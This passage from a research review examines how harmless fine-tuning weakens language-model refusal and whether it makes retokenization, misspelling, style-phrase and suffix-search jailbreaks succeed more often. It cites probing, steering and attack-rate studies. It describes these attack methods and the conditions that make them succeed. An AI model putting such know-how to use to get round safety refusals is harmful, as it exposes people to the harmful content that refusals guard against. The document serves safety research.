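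Wolf and colleagues argue that the refusal signal is gone, rather than moved to where the probe can't detect it, because a freshly fitted probe did no better under attack. For the original model, this check can't distinguish these possibilities. They fitted both probes to the model's activations on canonical prompts, so the probes were bound to agree. A probe trained on retokenized prompts would test whether the signal had moved.

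### Putting the signal back

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so even a perfect probe wouldn't show that losing this signal causes the unsafe answers. Steering can test this by changing the model's activations and observing its answers. Wolf and colleagues computed a refusal direction at layer 16 from the difference between harmful and harmless canonical prompts. They added it to the activations while OLMo-2-7B answered 80 retokenized requests that had all previously drawn unsafe answers.

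With the direction added, the model refused 63 of the 80 and gave unsafe answers to only 4 (5%). The other 13 answers were neither refusals nor unsafe. Adding a random direction of the same size left 74 unsafe answers (92.5%), so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. In an earlier run, before the formatting fix, the model refused 15% of the time with the direction at half strength, 76% at normal strength, and 100% at double strength.

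This is the best evidence in the retokenization work about why refusal fails. The part of the model that turns a refusal signal into a refusal still works when the request is split into unusual tokens, so too little of that signal must be reaching it during the attack. The fault could still be in the later layers, which might fail to build the signal from an altered request but respond to it when researchers add it directly.

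However, steering doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm, because the same dose also made it refuse 55% of harmless prompts. Much of the effect is therefore a push towards refusing anything. In the earlier run, the model refused 76% of the attacked requests and 55% of the harmless ones, which may mean that some trace of the attacked requests' harmfulness remained.

This evidence comes from very few models. Aswal and Jaiswal probed only Llama-3-8B, and Wolf and colleagues probed and steered only OLMo-2-7B. Li and colleagues ran their patching experiments on five model families, but on no model with more than 8 billion parameters. Neither probing team tested the other's kind of alteration, so the agreement about late layers comes from comparing different models, attacks and probes. Running respelled and retokenized versions of the same requests through one model would show whether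 both lose the same signal at the same depth.

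## What does harmless fine-tuning do to refusal of plainly written requests?

Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal, sometimes severely, though some combinations of model and dataset show no loss. All measurements in this section use harmful requests in ordinary spelling and canonical tokenization. They supply the "plain requests" row of the four-rate comparison and don't directly test tokenization attacks.

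The finding goes back to a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Much of the paper is about deliberately undoing safety training. Training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, made it comply with 89% of harmful requests. But they also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass (an "epoch") through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

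| Harmful answers, before → after | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ slightly between datasets because each dataset has its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Qi, Zeng and colleagues kept that prompt the same before and after training, so it can't explain the rise. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness, but they tested neither explanation.

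### How large is the loss in newer models?

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, repeated the Dolly test on three newer models. They trained each for one epoch with LoRA and scored its answers with StrongREJECT.

| Average StrongREJECT score | Before | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.204 |
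| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.224 |

The paper gives the starting scores for this test only in a plot, so the "before" column uses the scores for untranslated English requests from its experiment on other languages, which appear to be the same condition. By these figures, Llama's score rises more than elevenfold, and the Qwen scores rise to a little over twice their starting values. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was high at 0.0005, so a lower rate might do less damage.

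The best evidence on how much the loss of refusal varies comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA on 1,600 examples from one of five datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in the random seed. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly (instructions of many kinds), Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They then tested each model on 288 harmful requests, using greedy decoding.

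The table gives the share of requests that the seven main models complied with, as a range over the three seeds.

| Harmful compliance (%) | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34–59 | 34–58 | 36–43 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 25–26 | 25–32 | 23–34 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 64–68 | 46–52 | 77–92 | 22–25 | 23–28 |
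| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18–24 | 10–18 | 14–15 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19–29 | 29–48 | 7–12 | 24–36 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 16–24 | 11–19 | 10–36 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13–22 | 16–22 | 14–17 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |

Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models. Training on maths or medical questions usually did not increase it, and Gemma complied with fewer harmful requests after all six of those runs. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose rate rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K, a maths dataset. This matters because much of the evidence on retokenization comes from a smaller model in the same family.

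The random seed alone can greatly change how often a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. Qwen3-14B complied with 10% of them after one fine-tuning run on Code-Alpaca and 36% after another, so a study with one run per dataset could have reported either figure.

Cao and colleagues used two language models, and no human labels, to judge whether each answer complied with the request. The two judges agreed in 98.7% of cases for the main models, so the choice of judge matters little here, although they could share a bias.

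None of these models reasons at length before answering. Cao and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, a small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. After fine-tuning on the instruction datasets, it almost stopped reasoning, so its answers before and after weren't comparable. How benign fine-tuning affects refusal in reasoning models remains an open question.

### Does the model stop recognising harm?

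A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but answers anyway. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so Cao and colleagues used probes to tell them apart.

They trained probes on each original model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They probed the models at the last token of the request, where the model has just read all of it, and at the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer. The chat template is the fixed text that surrounds a request and tells the model where its answer should begin.

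To measure how well a probe separates the two groups, they used

d′ = (average score on harmful requests − average score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

and divided the fine-tuned model's d′ by the original's. A result of 1 means that the separation is unchanged.

| Median share of the original separation | Refusal weakened by 10 points or more | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
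| Last token of the template | 0.38 | 0.87 |

In all 138 models, harmfulness is as readable at the end of the request as it was before fine-tuning, even in one model that complies with 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the representations of harmful requests have moved towards those of harmless requests, which have not moved. The separation there is smaller in models whose compliance with harmful requests rose more, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering).

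The same pattern holds for individual requests. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 1 in the original model, harmful requests scored about 0.39 at the end of the template when fine-tuned models complied with them and 0.62 when they still refused. In one run that fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, the score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at that position, and the model answered the request. At the end of the request itself, the score rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90.

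The original model's scores poorly predicted which requests would get through. Similarly, with retokenization, the strength of OLMo-2-7B's refusal didn't predict which requests the search would get past it.

Some of the drift is unrelated to safety. Cao and colleagues trained another probe to tell long requests from short ones, and its separation at the end of the template also fell, to 0.58 in models whose refusal weakened and 0.72 in models whose refusal held. But the harmfulness probe's separation fell much further in the weakened models and followed refusal more closely.

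A bigger concern is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which makes them easier to tell apart. On requests from new sources, the weakened models kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 at the end of the template. The loss was still larger at the end of the template, but recognition of harm may not be completely intact. The probes also can't show that the drift causes the unsafe answers, and Cao and colleagues leave that question open.

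Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *DataShield* that, after benign fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B still recognises harm and has become more compliant overall. They compared two directions in the model's activations. One runs from harmful to harmless requests. The other, which they call the compliance direction, runs from refusals of harmful requests to harmful answers. After fine-tuning, harmful requests moved only slightly along the first direction and much further along the second. Harmful and harmless requests also remained visibly separate when plotted.

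On its own, "more compliant" nearly restates the result, since a model that answers more harmful requests is more compliant by definition. The compliance direction also mixes willingness to answer with harmful content, because every compliant example used to build it is a harmful answer. This analysis covers only one model. Its result matches the much larger study's finding that forgetting what counts as harmful isn't the main problem, but it doesn't establish what is. They also used compliance to predict which training examples do damage, and that test provides better support for their explanation.

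### Why can a small shift at the start undo a refusal?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. This "shallow alignment", as they call it, could explain the change at the end of the template.

On the researchers' set of harmful requests, 96% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once an answer has begun that way, even a model with no safety training tends to finish the refusal. The untuned Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin answers this way.

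They then checked whether training had taken this shortcut. For harmful answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-tuned and base models at each position. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time, although it refused nearly every harmful request without these tokens.

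The probability of a harmful answer can be split into two parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose safety training has cut the first part to 0.1% but left the second at 60%. The chance of a harmful answer is then 0.06%. If fine-tuning raises the first part to 30% and leaves the second unchanged, the chance becomes 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can lose most of its protection through a change in its opening words.

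Under greedy decoding, a small change in probabilities can switch the model abruptly from refusing to complying. If a refusal opening has a 51% chance and the start of a numbered list has 49%, the model refuses every time. If fine-tuning shifts two percentage points from the refusal to the list, the model starts the list every time and goes on to write the rest of the answer.

Qi, Panda and colleagues tracked benign fine-tuning token by token, and suggest that the early tokens of a model's answers may play an important role in the resulting loss of safety. Early tokens also changed most when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Six steps of that training raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

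Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the benign examples they rated most risky, then compared the models' token probabilities on harmful requests with those of the original models. The largest differences were again at the start of the answer. The speed of the change also fits with a shift concentrated in the first few tokens. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 points after 200 training examples and by 18 after 400, out of an eventual 22. Qi, Panda and colleagues provide stronger evidence than a correlation because they intervened in the fine-tuning. Holding the first few tokens close to their original probabilities prevented most of the loss of refusal.

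Shallow alignment explains why refusal is easy to lose, but it is less good at explaining why some datasets remove it and others don't. Answers to maths problems don't open with refusals either, yet fine-tuning on GSM8K had little effect on refusal in most models. This is possibly because harmful requests look more like open-ended instructions than like maths problems, so a model that learns to answer open-ended instructions also tends to answer harmful requests. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

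### What makes the loss larger or smaller?

The choice of training examples has the clearest effect. Zhang and colleagues gave each example in Alpaca and Dolly a score before any fine-tuning:

score = position of the example's answer along the compliance direction − position of the model's own answer

They approximated the model's own answer from its activations at the end of the prompt, to avoid generating thousands of answers. A high score means the training answer would pull the model towards compliance. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on 1,000 random examples, the 1,000 with the highest scores, or the 1,000 with the lowest. Here are the results for Dolly on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with Llama Guard as judge.

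| Attack success | Before | Random | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.5% | 20.0% | 86.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 13.0% | 85.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 10.5% | 88.0% | 8.5% |

Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring Alpaca examples gave success rates of 24% to 52%, compared with 0% to 1% for the lowest-scoring ones. So two samples of the same size from one harmless dataset can leave a model either largely safe or answering about half of harmful requests.

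The highest-scoring Dolly examples were mostly brainstorming and open questions with long answers. The lowest-scoring ones were mostly classification tasks, or questions about a passage supplied in the prompt. This resembles the difference between instruction datasets and exam questions in the larger study. Answer length is another possible explanation, because a model trained on short answers may reply to harmful requests too briefly for the judge to call the reply unsafe.

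Some "harmless" data is also borderline. One high-scoring Dolly example explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. But screening for harmful content isn't enough to preserve refusal. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated safest, the success rate still reached 54.5%.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also weaken refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise chat conversations, and its harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate rose to 15.4% when they trained it to write database queries instead, and to only 3.3% when they trained it on maths problems. Gemma-1.1-7B, which started at 1.8%, stayed below 3% after fine-tuning on each of the three tasks. A dataset's effect therefore depends on the model as well as the type of task.

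Evidence on the learning rate is thinner. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca at the recommended rate of 0.00002 and at 0.00005, and also tried smaller batches of examples. Higher rates and smaller batches generally produced more harmful answers. Training for more epochs didn't reliably do so, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

Learning rates are hard to compare across LoRA studies because LoRA multiplies its correction by a constant, which can differ between studies. The constant is conventionally a setting called alpha divided by the rank, which gives 16/128 = 0.125 for Orgad and colleagues and 32/16 = 2 for Cao and colleagues. Orgad and colleagues used the higher learning rate (0.0005, against 0.0002 for Cao and colleagues), but their run may have changed the model less than that rate suggests.

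Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did in the one large comparison. Averaged over the nine runs on the three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 76% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 44% after LoRA. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 52% and 27%. But Cao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for full fine-tuning and 0.0002 for LoRA, applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, and didn't match the two methods on how well the models learned the training task. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that LoRA is inherently safer.

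## Does harmless fine-tuning make tokenization attacks succeed more often?

In the only direct test so far, tokenization attacks succeeded more often after harmless fine-tuning. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on a public collection of everyday instructions, the share of harmful requests that a retokenization search got past the model rose from 40% to 50%. They did one training run on one model, and with 200 requests the rise is barely large enough to rule out chance. The test also can't show whether fine-tuning amplified the effect of retokenization, because they don't report how often the fine-tuned model answers the same requests with canonical tokenization.

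### The test on OLMo-2-7B

Most of their paper is about training methods that protect a model against retokenization. Ordinary fine-tuning was a baseline for those methods and is covered only in a few sentences and a table row in the appendices.

Wolf and colleagues fully fine-tuned the released chat model on Alpaca, with all prompts and answers in canonical tokenization. The data included no harmful requests. They then ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, using the attack from Geh and colleagues and the same 200 AdvBench requests as before. Llama Guard judged the answers.

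| Unsafe answers to retokenized requests | Before | After Alpaca | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 |
| Sampled answers | 45.8% | 53.7% | 7.9 |

Under greedy decoding, the attack succeeded on 100 of 200 requests instead of 80. The sampled result adds less support than it seems to, because both decoding methods use the same token sequence, found by a single search per request. A lucky search would therefore raise both figures.

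Both figures come from the same corrected attack code, because differences in code can distort a before-and-after comparison. Fixing two formatting errors in the code had changed the original model's attack success rate by 16.5 points, which is more than the effect measured here. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) similarly reports that correcting how attack code handles tokens raised measured success by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attacks.

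Wolf and colleagues also checked that their training code formats a conversation exactly as the model's own chat template does. So learning a different format isn't why the fine-tuned model became easier to attack.

Random retokenization succeeded on 22.8% of attempts against the original model, but only the searched attack has a reported result for the fine-tuned model. The measured rise therefore applies to an attacker who can see the model's output probabilities, and may or may not apply to one who splits tokens at random.

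### Does all ordinary fine-tuning have this effect?

Wolf and colleagues trained three other versions of OLMo-2-7B without any retokenized text, with mixed results. About 29% of the training prompts for all three were harmful AdvBench requests (none from the 200 test requests), and the rest were Alpaca instructions. AdvBench supplies no refusals, so the answers to the harmful prompts came from the original model, which almost always refuses them in canonical form.

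| Training, all on canonical text | Greedy | Change in points (95% interval) | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | – | 45.8% |
| Alpaca only, full fine-tuning | 50.0% | +10.0 (0.3 to 19.7) | 53.7% |
| Mixture, LoRA | 49.0% | +9.0 (−0.7 to 18.7) | 57.7% |
| Mixture, StochasTok at rate 0 | 41.5% | +1.5 (−8.1 to 11.1) | not reported |
| Mixture, self-distillation | 32.5% | −7.5 (−16.9 to 1.9) | 42.6% |

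The LoRA model was a control for a method that trains on each example in 30 different tokenizations. The control trained on 30 identical copies of each example, all in the canonical tokenization, for five epochs, so it processed every example 150 times. Its sampled rate rose by 11.9 points, the largest increase in the table.

StochasTok is a training method that randomly splits tokens in both prompts and answers. Training at a splitting rate of 0, which amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, hardly changed how often tokenization attacks succeeded. The attacks succeeded less often after self-distillation, in which the model trained on answers the original model had written.

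Alpaca training and self-distillation ended 17.5 points apart (interval 8 to 27), so not all fine-tuning on canonical text makes retokenization attacks more successful. It is much harder to say which feature of the training is responsible for the difference, because the two runs differ in the source of the answers, in whether the data included refusals, and possibly in length.

The length of the Alpaca run is uncertain because Wolf and colleagues describe it in two ways. In one appendix, every full fine-tuning run lasts 700 steps and draws 5,600 prompts. In another, the Alpaca run lasts three epochs. If each epoch covered all 30,861 Alpaca prompts in their pool, the model saw about 93,000 examples, more than 16 times as many as the self-distilled model. They do warn that the training budgets aren't matched.

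Wolf and colleagues write that the two models trained on "dataset answers", the Alpaca model and the LoRA control, became easier to attack than the original, while the self-distilled model did not. But their table lists the LoRA control among the models trained on the original model's answers. Vulnerability follows the source of the answers fairly closely if the text is right. If the table is right instead, one model trained on the original's answers became easier to attack by 9 points and another became harder to attack by 7.5, so the source of the answers can't explain the difference.

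The same table lists StochasTok among the models trained on the original model's answers. If that is right, the rate-0 run and the self-distillation run are nearly the same experiment, with the same mixture, the same number of steps and no retokenization. Yet their results are 9 points apart, nearly as much as the rise after Alpaca training. If the table is wrong here too, and the rate-0 run used Alpaca's answers, then training on dataset answers left attack success almost unchanged once the data included refusals. Neither possibility supports the claim that training on ordinary answers makes attacks succeed more often.

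### Could the ten-point rise be chance?

For two separate groups of 200 requests, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) = √0.00245 ≈ 0.0495

and the 95% interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.0495, or about 0.00 to 0.20. Before rounding, the lower end is 0.003. If Llama Guard had flagged 99 answers after fine-tuning instead of 100, the interval would include zero.

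This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty a little, because both models faced the same 200 requests. The uncertainty in a paired comparison depends on how many requests changed outcome. Suppose 40 requests failed against the original model but succeeded against the fine-tuned one, and 20 did the reverse. The net rise is still 20 requests, but the interval narrows to about 2.5 to 17.5 points. If the counts were 60 and 40, the interval would be as wide as the unpaired one. Wolf and colleagues give paired differences for several of their models, but not for this one.

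The Alpaca model's sampled rise of 7.9 points is similarly borderline. The original model's rate has a margin of error of plus or minus 5.2 points. If the Alpaca model's margin is about the same, the interval for the rise is roughly 0.5 to 15 points. The LoRA control's sampled rise of 11.9 points is clearer, with an interval of about 4.5 to 19 points on the same assumption.

All of these intervals cover only the choice of requests, not the randomness of training, because there is one Alpaca run with one seed. When Wolf and colleagues trained one of their defended models three times, greedy attack success ranged from 1% to 8%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the Alpaca result varies as much from seed to seed, the interval for its ten-point rise widens to about −2 to 22. This adjustment is rough, because variation near 0% may not predict variation near 50% well. On plain requests,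 as the previous section described, changing only the seed moved one model's compliance from 10% to 36%.

The judge's errors add a different kind of uncertainty. Wolf and colleagues read a sample of 56 flagged answers and found that about 70% were harmful. In a second sample of 50 answers, drawn from cases where their measuring tools disagreed, 67% of the flagged answers were harmful, and Llama Guard caught all 26 harmful answers. Both samples come from before the formatting fix, and one person labelled each.

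If 70% of the flagged answers were harmful for both models, the true rates would be about 28% and 35%, and the rise would shrink to 7 points. But the judge may make more mistakes on the fine-tuned model's answers, and nobody has checked whether it does. If only 56% of that model's flagged answers were harmful, compared with 70% for the original model, the rise would disappear.

A second judge would help here. Wolf and colleagues rescored some of their models with the HarmBench classifier, which lowered the self-distilled model's rate under greedy decoding from 32.5% to 13.0%, but they didn't rescore the Alpaca model or the LoRA control.

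All this leaves the rise more likely real than not, but one run can't settle it.

### Did plain requests lose protection too?

One of the four rates needed to check for amplification is missing.

| Unsafe answers, greedy decoding | Before | After Alpaca | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical requests | 0% | not reported | unknown |
| Searched retokenizations | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 |

Wolf and colleagues write that every model they re-evaluated refuses at least 97% of the 200 test requests in canonical form, and so they give no table of these rates. This may not fill the gap, because the accompanying list of nineteen models includes the original, the self-distilled model and the LoRA control but not the Alpaca model.

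Other studies suggest what the missing rate could be, but the range is too wide to be much use. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and tested them on all 520 AdvBench requests, counting an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 5.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cao and colleagues studied 138 fine-tuned models, of which OLMo-2-13B is the closest relative of this model. Its rate rose from 1% to between 19% and 29% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, though on different requests and with LoRA.

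*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that fine-tuning chat models from the Llama and DeepSeek families for one epoch on each of five harmless datasets, including Alpaca, left their safety training "largely intact". The learning rate was 0.00001, the same as Wolf and colleagues give for their full fine-tuning runs and half the 0.00002 that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used to fine-tune Llama-2 on Alpaca. The Alpaca model may therefore have kept refusing plain requests too.

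Amplification here is 10 points minus the rise on plain requests. If that rise was 5 points, as on Llama-2, amplification is about 5 points. If it was 19 points, as on GPT-3.5 Turbo, amplification is about −9 points, meaning that fine-tuning raised success more on plain requests than on tokenization attacks. The available figures therefore don't show whether amplification is positive or negative.

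Comparing odds has the same problem. The odds of success for retokenized requests rose 1.5-fold, from 0.67 to 1.0. For plain requests, the starting rate is so close to zero that even a tiny increase would multiply the odds by more than that. A rise from 0.5% to 2%, for example, multiplies them by about four.

The LoRA control does have the rates needed for a rough estimate. It refused at least 97% of plain requests, so unsafe answers to them can have risen by at most about 3 points. Unsafe answers to retokenized requests rose by 9 points with greedy decoding and 11.9 with sampling. Amplification, the difference between the two increases, is therefore at least about 6 points with greedy decoding and 9 with sampling.

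This is the paper's best evidence of amplification, but the fine-tuning was unusual. More than a quarter of the prompts in the mixture were plainly written AdvBench requests, and the model was trained to refuse them 150 times over. Customer-service transcripts, for example, would contain no such data. The result suggests that a model can keep refusing plain requests, with help from refusals in its training data, while becoming easier to attack through retokenization. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the change.

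### What about misspelled requests?

Wolf and colleagues don't report misspelling attacks on the Alpaca model. Their nearest result comes from a model they trained, using only harmless prompts, to respond to retokenized prompts as the original model responds to canonically tokenized ones.

With eight random character substitutions, the original model gave unsafe answers to 39 of 200 requests (19.5%) and the fine-tuned model to 53 (26.5%). The unpaired interval for the difference is about −1 to 15 percentage points. The retokenization search's success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.5% after the same fine-tuning. If both changes are real, harmless training can make one kind of tokenization attack more successful and the other less, so testing one can't replace testing the other.

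This result is only indirect evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because the training prompts included unusual tokenizations. But the data contained nothing harmful and the training answers came from the original model, so even this mild training may make a model less likely to refuse misspelled requests.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

No other published study appears to have attacked the same safety-tuned model with retokenized or misspelled harmful requests before and after benign fine-tuning, so there are no known replications or null results. Wolf and colleagues write that earlier fine-tuning work with retokenized inputs measured only how well models did their tasks.

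Of the work on retokenization, Steger and colleagues' study comes closest to answering this question. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on canonical text, then searched for tokenizations that would make it answer incorrectly. The search reduced its accuracy on the fine-tuning task from 94% to 6.1%. But they compared this model with others fine-tuned on randomly split text, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the weakness worse. Giving a wrong answer is also a different failure from answering a harmful request.

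On programming tasks, however, ordinary fine-tuning has made models more robust to altered prompts. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) measured relative degradation, the share of its performance a model loses when prompts are altered. For example, a model that solves 50 problems as written and 11 after alteration has lost 78%. The average loss was 78.2% before fine-tuning and 12.8% after fine-tuning on unaltered prompts, and one model did slightly better on altered prompts than on unaltered ones.

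This is a reason not to assume that training on clean text makes a model more fragile in general, but it is weak evidence about refusal. A tokenization attack works only if the model can still read the request, so a model that handles altered text better could also become more useful to an attacker.

Studies of misspelled harmful requests don't compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that random character changes raised attack success by at least 10% on average for nearly all the released models it covered, but it didn't fine-tune any of them and retest.

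*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) had almost everything the test needs. The study repeated LoRA fine-tuning of small Llama and Mistral models, with five random seeds for each run and a saved copy after every epoch. It measured safety with SORRY-Bench, which includes misspelled versions of its harmful requests, but used only the basic English versions. Running the misspelled versions on the same saved models would have given all four rates and shown how much they vary between seeds.

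*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the original SORRY-Bench requests and on versions altered in 20 styles, including misspelling, slang, persuasion, ciphers and translation. The models included Qwen2.5-3B and VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from it. VibeThinker-3B complied with more of the original requests than Qwen2.5-3B did (38.5% against 28.2%), but with fewer of the altered ones on average (29.0% against 38.0%).

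Taken at face value, that is the opposite of amplification. But the average combines misspellings with ciphers that a model may fail to decode, and Latif and colleagues give no separate figure for misspellings. VibeThinker's training also aimed at stronger reasoning and used a broad set of techniques, so its differences from Qwen don't show the effect of a short run of harmless supervised fine-tuning.

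## Does fine-tuning also make other prompt attacks more effective?

Fine-tuning can also make other prompt attacks more effective, although the measured increases in success rates after harmless fine-tuning range from a point or two, which could be chance, to about 70 points. Nearly all of these attacks keep the harmful request's usual spelling and tokens and add something around it, such as a style instruction, a role for the model to play or a string of nonsense. They can therefore show whether harmless training weakens refusal under attack in general, but not whether unusual tokens contribute.

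### Requests in a familiar style

Many harmful test requests contain a phrase like "create a list of" that has nothing to do with the harm. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) measured how such phrases affect refusal. They had GPT-4o cut the requests in seven benchmarks down to their core, using only words from the original request. A harmless request like "Write an article that explains the role of analytics in marketing" would become "Explain the role of analytics in marketing". They then gave 36 safety-tuned models both versions of 2,134 requests.

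The full version succeeded more often on 32 of the 36. The gap was widest for Mistral models and small or reversed for Gemma and Llama.

A shortened request is sometimes just a topic, though, with no instruction. Xiao and colleagues partly addressed this in a smaller experiment that added each of six styles to 50 shortened requests. Averaged over the 36 models, success rose by 1.5 points for a list, 13.4 for a news story and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. All the additions turn a topic into a full instruction, so the presence of an instruction can't by itself explain why the increases differ so much.

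In the public tuning data for the OLMo models, style phrases that helped harmful requests succeed were more common than those that didn't. To test whether training was the cause, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions rewritten as requests for lists or poems. Attack success rose for every pairing of training style and test style, and it rose most when the two styles matched. Adding instructions without a style phrase to the training data removed much of the increase.

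Larger runs used 10,000 instructions per style. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success on harmful requests written in the style of the training data.

| Llama-3.1-8B trained on | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
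| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

The last column shows SafeStyle, the paper's proposed defence, which adds 50 safety examples rewritten to match the style of the fine-tuning data. It prevented the rise in every style, while ordinary safety examples did not fully prevent it in three. SafeStyle's advantage over ordinary examples is much smaller on data with mixed styles. Training Llama on Dolly raised attack success by 41.6 points without safety examples, but lowered it by 3.7 points with ordinary examples and 4.5 points with style-matched ones.

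The same training had different effects on other models. Fine-tuning on legal documents raised attack success by 70.5 points on Qwen2.5-3B, but fine-tuning on news stories raised it by only 1.6 points on Gemma-3-12B.

For two of the styles, Xiao and colleagues also tested Llama on the benchmark requests in their original wording. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, they are enough to calculate the amplification, unlike the figures from the Alpaca test on OLMo-2.

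| Rise in points after training on | Original wording | Style of the training data | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 0.8 | 34.2 | 33.4 |
| Legal documents | 52.3 | 56.7 | 4.4 |

After news training, attack success rose by an average of only 1.6 points across all six styles, so it must have fallen slightly across the other five. Legal training weakened refusal in almost every style. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusal of one style of attack or of most styles, and the type of attack doesn't determine which.

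The experiment most relevant to tokenization attacks separated a style's meaning from its wording. After training on instructions that began "Create a list to", the model also became more likely to answer harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The increase was considerably smaller for requests that began with the same words but didn't ask for a list. This means the model had mostly learned to comply with requests for lists, and much less with a particular sequence of tokens.

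### Nonsense strings found by search

Some attacks add a string of tokens to the request and keep swapping tokens in that string until a compliant answer becomes more likely. The search for retokenizations is similar, but it changes how the request is split into tokens instead of adding text.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, ran three such attacks (GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ) on Llama-3.1-8B before and after LoRA fine-tuning on four harmless datasets and two harmful ones. They ran the attacks on 80 HarmBench requests, with five attempts each, and used all 400 requests for the plain test without an attack.

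| Attack success after training on | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 17.0% |
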